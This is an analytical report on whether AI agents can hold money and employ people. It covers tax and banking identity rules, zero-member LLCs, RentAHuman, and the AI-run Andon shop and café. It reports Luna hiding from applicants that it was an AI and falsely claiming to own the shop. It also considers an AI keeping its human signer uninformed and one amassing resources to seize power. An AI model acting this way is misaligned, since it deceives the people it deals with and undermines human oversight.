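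According to the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, every application for an employer identification number must name a responsible party who controls the business and manages its funds. The responsible party must be a person and must supply a taxpayer number. A stand-in with little control over the company's assets does not qualify. *EIN Kleine Komplikation*, a note on the policy by the law firm Nossaman, explains that the IRS wants to prevent fraud and avoid "zombie entities" with no living person to contact.

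So, as BlockEden.xyz itself points out, either Manfred's application named a human, most likely Conder, or it was inaccurate. The first is much more plausible. Manfred would then have done roughly what an accountant does for a client, which is impressive for software but doesn't make it the owner.

It is harder to establish who would pay if something went wrong. Rentier Digital writes that Conder answers for the company if it breaks a contract or injures somebody, but shows no guarantee signed by him, and a guarantee normally covers only the debts it describes. Most accounts describe Manfred's company as a limited liability company (LLC), which generally protects its owners from its debts. A painter it failed to pay would sue the company first, and could pursue Conder only if he had guaranteed the debt or done something wrong himself.

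Anyone Manfred harmed could also argue that Conder had been careless, or that the software was defective. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that American courts will ask whether a safer design was feasible, such as one that required human approval for high-stakes actions. In all these cases the money would come from a person or a company, because the agent has none of its own.

### Contracts and wages

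An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to a contract. But most American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can make a contract on someone's behalf even if no human knew about it at the time. Redwerk describes a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot offered a discount that did not exist and a tribunal made the airline honor it. Similarly, a worker hired by an AI agent may have a valid contract with whoever deployed the agent, if the worker can find out who that is.

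A company can be the employer of record while an AI makes its decisions. It needs an employer identification number before it can start a payroll, and it has to withhold taxes from its workers' pay. If the company doesn't hand over the taxes it withheld, the IRS can collect them from the individuals who were responsible for paying them and willfully failed to. Someone who signs for an AI's company and ignores what it does could therefore lose a good deal of money.

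### What a bank has to find out

Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 is the basis of customer identification at American banks. Before opening an account for an individual, a bank must get a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and it must then verify the customer's identity. Manfred has no date of birth, so it could not be the customer.

A company can be the customer, but under a rule the Treasury issued in 2016, the bank must identify any individual who owns at least 25 percent of the company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company might have no owner with that large a share, but it must always name someone who runs it.

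According to Rentier Digital, Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said in March 2026 that AI agents could not open bank accounts because they would fail the identity check. Manfred did not disprove this, because although it could apply on behalf of a company, a human presumably had to pass the check.

Meow, a firm that lets agents apply for business accounts, divides the application between the agent and its owner. According to Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, the agent creates the account and retrieves the passcode from the owner's email. The owner then has to enter a Social Security number, photograph a driver's license and take a selfie. Meow says it requires a human for these steps "by design, not by limitation."

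The Corporate Transparency Act, which BlockEden.xyz mentions as another hurdle, required companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. That leaves the IRS and the bank as the main institutions that ask who is behind a new American company.

An identity check establishes who is responsible for an account, but not necessarily who runs it. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), an update from the law firm Hunton, points out that a bank's systems cannot distinguish a customer from an AI agent using that customer's password. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab said they keep outside agents from acting in customers' accounts. Schwab's chief executive said the company blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week to move money. Wells Fargo still allows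 agents, but under terms that took effect in November, it treats anything they do as authorized by the customer.

The banks that keep AI agents out do so partly for security and partly because an agent could move a household's savings to wherever they earn the most interest, which by one estimate would cost banks $47 billion a year. Other banks may see this as an opportunity, so an AI with a cooperative owner can probably find one that accepts it. That bank would still monitor the AI's transactions after opening the account.

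### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law leads to much the same result. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. The Commission never proposed this, and in 2020 Parliament called for a clear rule that AI systems have no legal personality. From December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will instead make manufacturers liable for defective AI software without proof of negligence.

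The United Kingdom requires every company to have at least one human director. Since November 2025, its company register has been phasing in identity checks for directors and the people who control companies. In 2023, the UK Supreme Court ruled that an AI could not be the inventor on a patent application because an inventor must be a natural person. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems in a 2025 discussion paper, though it called the idea radical.

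Banks in London and Paris must identify the humans who own or control a corporate customer. If they can't find any, they must identify a senior manager instead. A company with nobody in it would therefore have trouble opening an account there, just as it would in New York.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, saw a way for software to get most of the powers of a legal person without becoming one. He set out the argument in 2014, in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*:

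1. One person can form an LLC and be its only member, as the law calls its owners.
2. The company's operating agreement, the contract that governs it, can oblige it to do whatever a piece of software decides.
3. The only member can then resign.
4. If the company survives this, the software controls a legal person that no human owns.

The software would still own nothing, but the company could hold property, hire people and go to court, and it would do so only as the software directed.

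Lawyers have mostly attacked the last step. Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without members. Bayern thought that the operating agreement could override this rule, but the lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected his reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). No court seems to have decided the matter.

Even if Bayern is right about company law, the company would still have to meet tax and banking rules. A business has to tell the IRS within 60 days when its responsible party changes, so once the founder left, the company would need to name another person. A bank would also want to know which individual was running it. Bayern's company could therefore exist legally but would struggle to keep its tax records in order and to open an account, both of which it would need to pay people lawfully.

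Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he described online businesses that take payment in digital currency and contract with humans for work that has to be done offline, which is close to the AI employer that the reply imagines. He expected software-controlled companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. An algorithm could also use a company's identity to trade and grow rich without anyone realizing it was an algorithm.

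LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this. They often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another jurisdiction if the rules change. States also compete for company fees, which gives them a reason to keep the rules loose. The Treasury's exemption of American companies suggests he was right about what governments know. But he was writing about who may control a company, and a company also has to satisfy a bank to pay wages in dollars.

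The competition between states has since extended to AI. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company", a new kind of company whose daily business an AI agent would manage. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. In 2023, Nay argued that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI from running a company with no human in charge. He and Patibanda-Sanchez now argue that a ban would fail and push such companies offshore, so it is better to give them a legal form that people can sue.

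Under their proposal:

- The company would have one member, a person or another company, who must keep it supplied with enough capital.
- It would keep a log of what it did and tell everyone it dealt with that it was a test.
- Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it.
- Its member would not owe its debts, except after failing to fund it properly or using it for fraud or willful lawbreaking.
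- It could not engage in banking, and the whole program would end after 30 months.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft from June that would need the votes of three fifths of each house to pass. Spotlight Delaware reports that legislators will probably introduce it in 2027. Jenkins (2026), writing on a corporate law blog, notes that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the protection for owners would work, and asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

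Jenkins's joke has a serious point. Manfred needed someone to put his name to its company, and that person took a risk. Limiting the risk makes it easier for an AI to find such a person. The capital requirement and the logs would have the opposite effect, but they would bind only companies that chose to enter the program, and an AI that wanted to hide would not apply.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

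Some states have instead barred AI from legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, objects and features of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws would stop a court or an agency from treating Manfred as a person, but they don't stop an AI from running a company that a human owns.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further than denying AI systems personhood. It would also bar them from holding property, including financial accounts, and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. That could cause problems for ClawBank, since Conder's own software company is in Kent, Ohio. The bill had not become law when Rentier Digital wrote about it in 2026, and it lapses if the legislature does not pass it by December 31.

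The *Open Letter to Ohio House Reps*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to a clause that would void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable." The letter describes an agent that keeps harming people after the person who deployed it has died, and another whose deployer was always anonymous. If the law bars suits against the agent, the people harmed may have no one to sue.

This gap is real but smaller than the letter suggests. People can often sue a dead person's estate, and they might also sue the agent's developer. Letting them sue the agent would help only if it had assets that a court could seize. The agent would then have to be able to own property, which the bill's supporters want to prevent.

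In a speech to AI scientists on October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez believe that a legal identity would make responsibility clearer, because it gives victims a definite target for their claims. Which view is right may depend on whether the humans behind the AI also remain liable. Under the Delaware proposal, the owner mostly would not, which supports the Pope's concern.

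### What a crypto wallet changes

A crypto wallet consists of a private key, which is a long secret number, and an address derived from it. To make a payment, the holder uses the key to produce a digital signature. The computers that run the network check that the signature matches the address, but not who or what produced it. Software that has the key can therefore spend the tokens, even though a court would not recognize it as their owner.

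A crypto wallet separates ownership from control more sharply than a bank account does. The owner of a bank account can ask the bank to lock an agent out, but if an AI had the only copy of a wallet's key, the legal owner might win in court and still be unable to get the tokens. Stablecoins are a partial exception, because the companies that issue the main ones can freeze them. A 2025 US law requires issuers to be able to do so under a lawful order.

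The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* describes a loan that used this separation. An AI agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own key and received stablecoins in a wallet that no bank or exchange controls. The agent was also supposed to manage the repayments. The lender called this the first loan to an AI, but the agent's human operator had to pass an identity check, which gave the lender a particular person to pursue if the agent did not pay.

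In the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom, firms that exchange tokens for ordinary money must also identify their customers. Most landlords and shops do not accept tokens, so workers paid in them would eventually have to identify themselves to one of these firms, which might ask where the tokens came from. An AI that paid thousands of people this way would depend on all of them having satisfactory answers. It would also have to buy its transformers and electricity from companies that mostly expect bank transfers.

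### Tying every AI to a person

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, propose extending the idea behind customer identification from payments to everything an AI does. They begin with the problem of working out which AI did what. An agent can copy itself, hand work to other companies' models and disappear when the job is over, so the victim of a harmful act may not know whom to blame.

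Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for a link between each AI action and a human who answers for it. To create that link, they propose "algorithmic corporations" that humans would own and AIs would run. Such a company could hold property and make contracts, but its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. Anyone who received an offer from it could trace the certificate to the owners, who would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt this system voluntarily, so they want to make it mandatory.

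Such a certificate would be quite useful to someone offered a job by an unknown employer. They could trace a valid certificate to a human and treat a missing one as a warning. But that human might know little about the AI's plans, or might sympathize with them, as Andy Ayrey half-jokingly did with Truth Terminal's.

Arbel and colleagues also think that holding humans responsible will not be enough, since an agent may cause harm without telling anyone. They want courts to be able to take property from the algorithmic corporation, so that an AI pursuing some goal would have a reason to obey the law. That might work on an AI that expects to remain subject to the law for a long time. An AI preparing to seize power would be harder to deter with fines, and in the meantime the corporation would give it a lawful way to accumulate money and hire people.

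### What a willing person can supply

The table sorts the barriers by whether they keep an AI from owning money or only from using it.

| Barrier | Does it stop ownership? | Does it stop use? | What a human can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI is not a legal person | Yes | No | Ownership of the money or the company |
| The IRS needs a responsible party | No, it concerns control | No | A name and taxpayer number |
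| Banks must identify customers | Yes, an AI cannot be the account holder | Only if nobody will pass the check | Identity documents |
| Some banks block outside agents | No | Yes, at those banks | The same payments, made by hand |
| Workers need a legal employer | Yes, an AI cannot be the employer | No | A company that owes the wages and taxes |
| State bans on AI personhood | Yes | No, though Ohio's bill would bar AI managers | Ownership, and in Ohio a human manager |
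| Exchanges must identify customers | No | Only when tokens become currency | Identity documents |

Most of these barriers keep an AI from owning money, but few prevent it from using money if a person is willing to sign for it. One signer can be enough even for a company with thousands of workers. Such a person may not be hard to find. Conder apparently signed for Manfred to promote a product, and many business owners would sign for an agent that made them money.

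The signer still matters because he can close the account and the police can find him. To keep paying its workers, an AI would have to keep him content, or at least keep him from learning anything that would make him stop cooperating.

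## RentAHuman: an open market where AI agents post jobs

An AI that has money and a person to sign on its behalf still has to find workers. It could look on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post jobs for people. Hundreds of thousands of people have signed up, so finding willing workers looks like one of the easier conditions for the reply to meet, though few of those people seem to have earned anything.

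### How an agent hires someone

A developer first connects an agent to the site. The agent can use the site's API, an interface through which programs send requests directly, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside services. Hiring then takes four steps:

1. The agent searches a directory of people by location, skill and hourly rate. It can write to one of them or post a job, which the site calls a bounty, for anyone to apply for.
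2. It picks a worker and puts the payment into escrow, so that neither side has the money while the job is under way.
3. The worker does the job and uploads proof, usually a photo that records the time or place.
4. The agent compares the proof with its instructions and releases the payment.

Becher (2026) writes in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that payment goes out automatically once the agent accepts the proof. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports that the site adds an 18 percent fee to the client's bill. For a $100 job, the client therefore pays $118 and the worker gets $100 before expenses and tax.

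RentAHuman has worked as intended in some cases. Semafor reports that an AI agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more. Other early postings offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour to play exhibition badminton.

### What the company has become

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, built the site in a day and a half with AI coding tools. He and his co-founder, Patricia Tani, launched it on February 1, 2026, and within days it had more than 145,000 sign-ups. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found more than 160,000 people on the site but only 81 agents posting jobs, or about 2,000 people for each agent.

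Sign-ups have since slowed. The site counted about 590,000 people in March and 776,000 by July. Its homepage shows 787,000, and Clubic reports more than 800,000.

Y Combinator, an investor in young startups, accepted the company into its spring 2026 program. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page lists a team of three. On that page, Liteplo says the site reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. The site also sold workers verified accounts for $9.99 a month, and about 2,000 subscribers would have brought in the same amount, so the revenue need not mean that agents were hiring many people.

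The company now gathers data for AI and robotics firms, for instance by paying people to record themselves doing household chores. These workers are helping to train robots that could make AI less dependent on human labor. The company also mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat but gives no results. A laundromat needs workers who come back every day and someone to repair its machines, so it would be a better test than an errand of whether an AI can secure labor by paying for it.

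Human customers can use the site too. Its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises workers who will put a customer's sign on a busy corner, compare designs or test software. The customer can choose the worker or let an agent do it. The appeal to human customers may mean that agents alone were not bringing in enough business.

### Which jobs came from an AI

On February 20, 2026, independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar downloaded all 303 postings then visible to the public, which they analyze in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. The site had about 539,000 registered workers at the time. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the postings offered less than $10. A single posting could have places for hundreds of workers, and the 303 postings had 12,049 places in total.

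The site gives each poster an ID that shows how the posting arrived. By this measure, 204 postings came through the ordinary website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The 99 postings from the API and MCP, which Mehta and Deshkumar call "programmatic" channels, made up about a third of the total and came from 28 accounts.

A programmatic posting does not necessarily come from an AI acting on its own. A person can write a short script that posts jobs through the API without any AI, and an agent connected through MCP may have an owner who wrote or approved the job. An agent that operates a web browser, however, looks like a person using the website, so Mehta and Deshkumar call one third a lower bound. It is a lower bound for automated posting, but the share that came from autonomous AI could be much smaller.

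The researchers also looked for signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names User, Claude and AnalogLabor. Other accounts reused nearly identical text. A few postings told workers to send their results to 127.0.0.1, an address that always refers to the sender's own computer. This is good evidence that software posted the jobs and that nobody checked them closely, but it doesn't establish who decided that the jobs needed doing.

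One posting asked for someone to meet "my human David" at a club in Barcelona at 7:30 p.m. with a cold Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar see no sign that a person reviewed the posting, though David presumably asked for the Pepsi. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot's shell and explained, "I need a body." An agent may have come up with this request on its own, or its owner may have told it to ask.

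Workers had even less information than the researchers about who had posted a job. The site labeled 300 of the 303 postings as coming from a human, including all 99 programmatic ones. People who join a site called RentAHuman presumably expect to work for an AI sometimes, but they could not tell from the label which jobs came from one. The hiring was therefore less transparent than the site's advertising suggests.

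About 5.5 percent of the views of ordinary postings led to an application, against 4.8 percent for programmatic ones. If workers had known which postings were programmatic, this small gap would suggest that they hardly minded an AI employer. But they did not know how the postings were labeled, so the gap may only reflect how well the postings were written.

Some postings sought help with fraud, impersonation or other abuse, and the site seems to have done little to screen them out.

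### Many applicants, little paid work

Mehta and Deshkumar give conflicting figures for how many people applied and how many got a job. At one point they write that 295 of the 303 postings were at least partly filled, which can't be right, because 168 were still open and 50 had been canceled. They then treat 295 as the number of places filled, which would be 2.4 percent of the 12,049 on offer, but a table in the paper gives the share as 0.8 percent.

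| | Text of the study | Table in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Places filled | 295 | 0.8 percent, or about 96 |
| Applications | 50,953 | 29,953 |
| Applications per filled place | About 170 | About 310 |

The table's figure for applications does match the sum of its figures for the three channels. By either version, more than 97 percent of the places were unfilled despite tens of thousands of applications. Even if all 295 places had paid the median price, workers would have earned about $7,400 in total.

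The company's own count is higher. Tani told Becher in March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar saw only public postings from the first weeks, and agents can also book people directly, so both counts could be right. Even if each of the 5,500 jobs had gone to a different person, fewer than 1 percent of the registered workers would have had one.

Becher also reports that there were almost 50 workers for every available job. The true ratio was probably higher, because the site's total of "bounties" seems to count each place in a posting, so a single posting for 500 people would add 500 to the total.

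WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days that February looking for work on the site and earned nothing, as he describes in an article that Ars Technica republished as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). He cut his rate to $5 an hour and still got no offers, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, but heard nothing back. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and emailed him as well. Rogers found that the founders of such startups were closely directing their supposedly autonomous agents, often to advertise themselves.

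Some people did the work and still had trouble getting paid. In March an agent called Klawfman offered $270 for a job that involved returning a lobster to the sea and filming it. Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez did this, then complained of working for two days without pay. Futurism reports that the agent said the money had left escrow, while its operators blamed the site, which they said "barely works for human users."

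Mehta and Deshkumar had a similar experience when one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. He followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted his application, so he was never owed anything. The researchers suspect that many clients get free work this way, because 35 of the 37 postings marked "completed" had no place filled. Some of these clients may instead have paid workers outside the site or closed a posting without hiring anyone.

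Some failures were not the employer's fault. Futurism found that a $40 job to collect a package from a San Francisco post office had drawn 30 applications but was still not done after two days. An agent that attracts many applicants still has to choose one and get the job finished.

### Who owes the wages

An AI cannot owe wages because it is not a legal person. Clubic reports that RentAHuman's terms instead make the client behind the agent responsible for the agent's actions and for paying the people it hires. But a worker who has dealt only with an agent may not know who the client is. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, lists three parties the worker's contract might be with: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the site itself.

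The lawyer also asks whether such a worker is an employee, which would bring more protection. Courts disagree even about Uber's drivers. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their work. In January 2026 an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. An agent's instructions can be more exact than a human manager's, which the lawyer thinks strengthens the case for calling the worker an employee. That seems reasonable for someone who works for the same agent every day, but less convincing for someone who runs one $25 errand and is free to ignore the next.

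RentAHuman calls itself an intermediary and leaves tax and insurance to its users. A courier hurt on the way to a pickup may therefore have only his own insurance, unless he can show the client was at fault.

An agent using the site is also limited to hiring people whom the site and its payments company, Stripe, are willing to pay. When the lawyer signed up from Iran, the site told him that bounties were not available in his country. Workers withdraw their earnings through Stripe, which carries out some identity checks.

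### Who answers for a crime

The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical agent trying to learn a person's daily routine. It could divide the job into small observations and pay a different stranger for each. Every errand would look harmless, and no worker would know that the errands added up to stalking.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, expects a worker's guilt in such cases to depend on what the worker knew. Under the innocent agent principle, a courier tricked into delivering stolen goods is innocent, and the law treats the person who tricked him as the offender. When an AI does the tricking, there may be no one to treat as the offender, because the law does not recognize an AI as having a guilty mind.

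Krook works through three situations:

- A user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it.
- Nobody knows who the user is or what the user intended.
- A user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people to help.

A user who orders a crime plainly has a guilty mind, so the main difficulty is tracing the order back through several agents. The gap is more serious when the user asked for something lawful. That case is also the closest to a misaligned AI, whose owner may not know what it is planning.

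To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. He would also make developers strictly liable for some harms to the public. Strict liability makes sense for users because it gives them a reason to watch their agents. It is harsher on workers, because a person paid by an agent to note when a shop closes has little chance of finding out why the agent wants to know.

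But holding workers liable would make hidden hiring more expensive. If an unexplained errand carried a 1 percent chance of a $2,000 fine, the expected cost to the worker would be $20, so an errand that now pays $25 would have to pay about $45. Risk-averse workers would want even more, or would insist on knowing what the job was for.

### What people have agreed to do

Signing up is weak evidence of willingness to work for an AI, because it is free and some people, including the Iranian lawyer, did it out of curiosity. Applications are better evidence, and tens of thousands came in within about two weeks for jobs with a median price of $25, on a site whose advertising is all about AI employers. Many people evidently don't mind much whether a person or an AI hires them for an errand. In these early weeks, there were fewer jobs than people who wanted them.

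A worker can run an errand on a free afternoon and keep his regular job, though, so he gives up only whatever else he would have done that afternoon. A technician who went to work full time in an AI's chip factory would have to give up a career somewhere else, and he would need to believe that the AI would still be paying him in several years. The East India Company attracted soldiers partly because it paid more regularly than its rivals, while some people on RentAHuman could not get paid for two days' work.

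Errands also avoid the problem of keeping workers honest over time. In the no-shirking condition from the discussion of Ford, a worker behaves well because he has a good job to lose. Someone who takes a single task has no such job. The rate $b$ at which jobs end is then very high, and so is the premium $c(r+b)/q$ that would keep him honest.

Escrow lets the AI avoid paying that premium by holding the money until the worker proves that the job is done. This works when a photo is enough proof, as it is for a package left on a doorstep. But a photo of a machine in a chip factory does not show whether the technician set it correctly, and the AI may discover a mistake only after it has released the payment.

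## Andon Market and Andon Café: people employed under an AI manager

Errands on RentAHuman are usually finished the same day, but a power plant needs people who come back every day. Andon Labs, which ran the vending machines, has tested lasting jobs at two small businesses managed by AI agents, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both opened in April 2026. Only a handful of people have worked at them, but they are the best evidence so far on how people behave when an AI manages them for months.

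### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Market sells candles, board games, books and tote bags in Cow Hollow, a fashionable shopping district. Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, manages the shop. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, got the permits and gave Luna a budget of $100,000. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Rent for the three years comes to $270,000, so the shop could not stay open on its budget alone.

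Luna works through email, a phone line, the chat service Slack, a corporate card and the shop's security cameras. Customers pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they are buying. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said that it owned and operated the shop and described Andon Labs as a board of advisers. Legally this is wrong, since Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. In practice they divide the work like this:

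| Task | Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lease and permits | None | Andon Labs signed the lease and got the permits |
| Stock, prices and opening hours | Decides | Staff do the physical work |
| Painting and decorating | Found contractors on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid and reviewed them | Contractors did the work |
| Choosing staff | Advertised, interviewed and selected | Andon Labs became the legal employer |
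| Shifts | Draws up the schedule | Andon Labs arranges the pay if Luna cancels a shift |
| Sales | Takes the order by phone | The customer taps a card to pay |

The contractors were not Andon Labs' employees. Luna found them, told them what to do and paid them with company money. It had trouble hiring at first and picked a painter in Afghanistan, apparently after getting stuck near the top of Yelp's list of locations.

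### What the applicants were told

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed people by phone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Some computer science students applied out of curiosity, but Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers. By August, Luna had hired three people in all, at least one of them part-time.

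Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own launch post. It explained that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because this would confuse people and put off good applicants. It told the truth when the subject came up. When one applicant remarked that she couldn't see Luna's face because its camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

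This falls between open and hidden hiring. Anyone who took the job would soon find out that the manager was an AI, but some people were interviewed without knowing it. Luna seems to have decided on its own not to tell them, and its motive was to get better applicants. An AI employer may therefore come to conceal what it is without having a sinister purpose.

Luna may also have been wrong about what applicants would do. Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, said in the first line of its job ad that an AI was hiring. About 30 people applied anyway, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Some had doctorates or worked in technology, but Mona chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. He dressed up for his video interview, though Mona took part only by voice.

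So being open about the AI did not keep a qualified barista away. But it may have attracted people who were more curious about the AI than interested in the work, and nobody knows how many experienced baristas read the first line and did not apply.

### Luna as a manager

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether anyone could come in. It also planned for too few people on a busy weekend, but revised the plan after talking to the staff. Moneywise describes an early Sunday shift that Luna assigned to an Andon Labs employee who wasn't working that day.

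Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* interview with a clerk named Felix, who said that he almost seemed to be running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna, the AI manager, tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores it to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes how flexible it is about time off.

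Felix's disobedience is probably good for the shop, because he can see things that Luna can't. An AI that managed a power plant through cameras would depend on the same kind of judgment from its workers, and it might struggle to tell a technician ignoring a foolish order from one sabotaging the plant.

The shop also shows the problems an employer can cause by keeping too much control. In June, two visitors from the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty was ready to help but had no authority to take payment. The visitors then spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sometimes did not reply and sent them payment links that failed, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

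Some complaints are more serious than these mishaps. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international register of AI incidents, classes Luna's false statements and its surveillance of the staff as harm that has already happened. In April, the local news site SFist ran a headline saying that Luna paid female employees less. A difference in pay could come from experience, bargaining or bias, and two or three salaries are too few to show which.

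Luna has not made a profit. It lost about $13,000 early on and calculated that the shop had to take in around $500 a day, or about $15,000 a month, to break even. Half of that would go on rent. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, visited in September and wrote that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

### The dismissal in August

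On August 14, 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee, which the company believed no AI boss had done before. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, including one they worked alone, when they opened the shop 68 minutes late.

TechFeed reports that six days before hiring anyone, Luna wrote a handbook that set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for further ones. An employee late for three shifts out of four would normally get the warning within a week or two of full-time work. But Luna lost track of the handbook. It formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it did nothing that put the employee's job at risk.

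*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems besides the employee's lateness. The employee once asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote back "STOP" when the employee announced a trip to the store while nobody else was there to watch the shop.

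The dismissal then went through these steps:

1. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules.
2. It asked Luna to assess whether the employee was still a good fit.
3. Luna recommended parting ways.
4. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and accepted it.
5. A person broke the news to the employee. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had said that this would be best done in a conversation.

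In Barmann's account, Luna itself informed the employee of the dismissal, but in all the other reports a human carried it out.

Calling this the first firing by an AI therefore overstates Luna's role. Asking a manager to look up the rule on lateness and then reconsider an employee who is always late comes close to suggesting the answer, and Andon Labs admitted that Luna had "needed a nudge." Still, Luna could have recommended another warning.

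Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, thought a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner. Luna had the information it needed but didn't act on it. An employer with cameras ought to be very good at catching people who shirk, but in the no-shirking condition from the discussion of Ford, being caught matters only if the worker loses the job as a result. Under Luna, being caught had almost no consequences until somebody else stepped in. An AI with a better memory might enforce its rules on the first day they applied. Petersson told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless" in following goals, and he worried about letting such models fire people.

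Just after dismissing someone for lateness, Luna hastily recommended a replacement who seemed underqualified and had missed the first interview.

### The café in Stockholm

Mona had a smaller budget than Luna but did more of the official work. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers, and got a permit for outdoor seating. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at the time, with instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

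The permit also took work from other people because Mona's sketch of the seating was faulty. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, criticizes Andon Labs for experimenting on people who never agreed to take part. The baristas knew what they had signed up for, but the officials who handled the permit and the suppliers who got Mona's emails marked "EMERGENCY" had not signed up.

The café also passed a Swedish labor inspection, which Petersson called one of the experiment's most striking moments. This suggests that an AI can run a workplace that meets ordinary legal standards. It is weaker evidence that the AI met them by itself, because Andon Labs backed the café and could correct anything Mona missed.

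Mona had trouble with working hours. B1 TV's Romanian article *În Stockholm a apărut prima cafenea administrată de AI*, based on AFP's reporting, says the pay was competitive but Mona messaged employees at any hour of the night and ignored requests for leave. Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. It also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, and the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes.

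Most of these are oversights. An AI doesn't sleep, so it can send a message at 3 a.m. with no effort and no reminder that the recipient is in bed. A company could fix this with a rule that holds messages until morning. Problems with leave are harder to fix with a rule, because somebody has to find cover, and on a staff of two there may not be anyone available.

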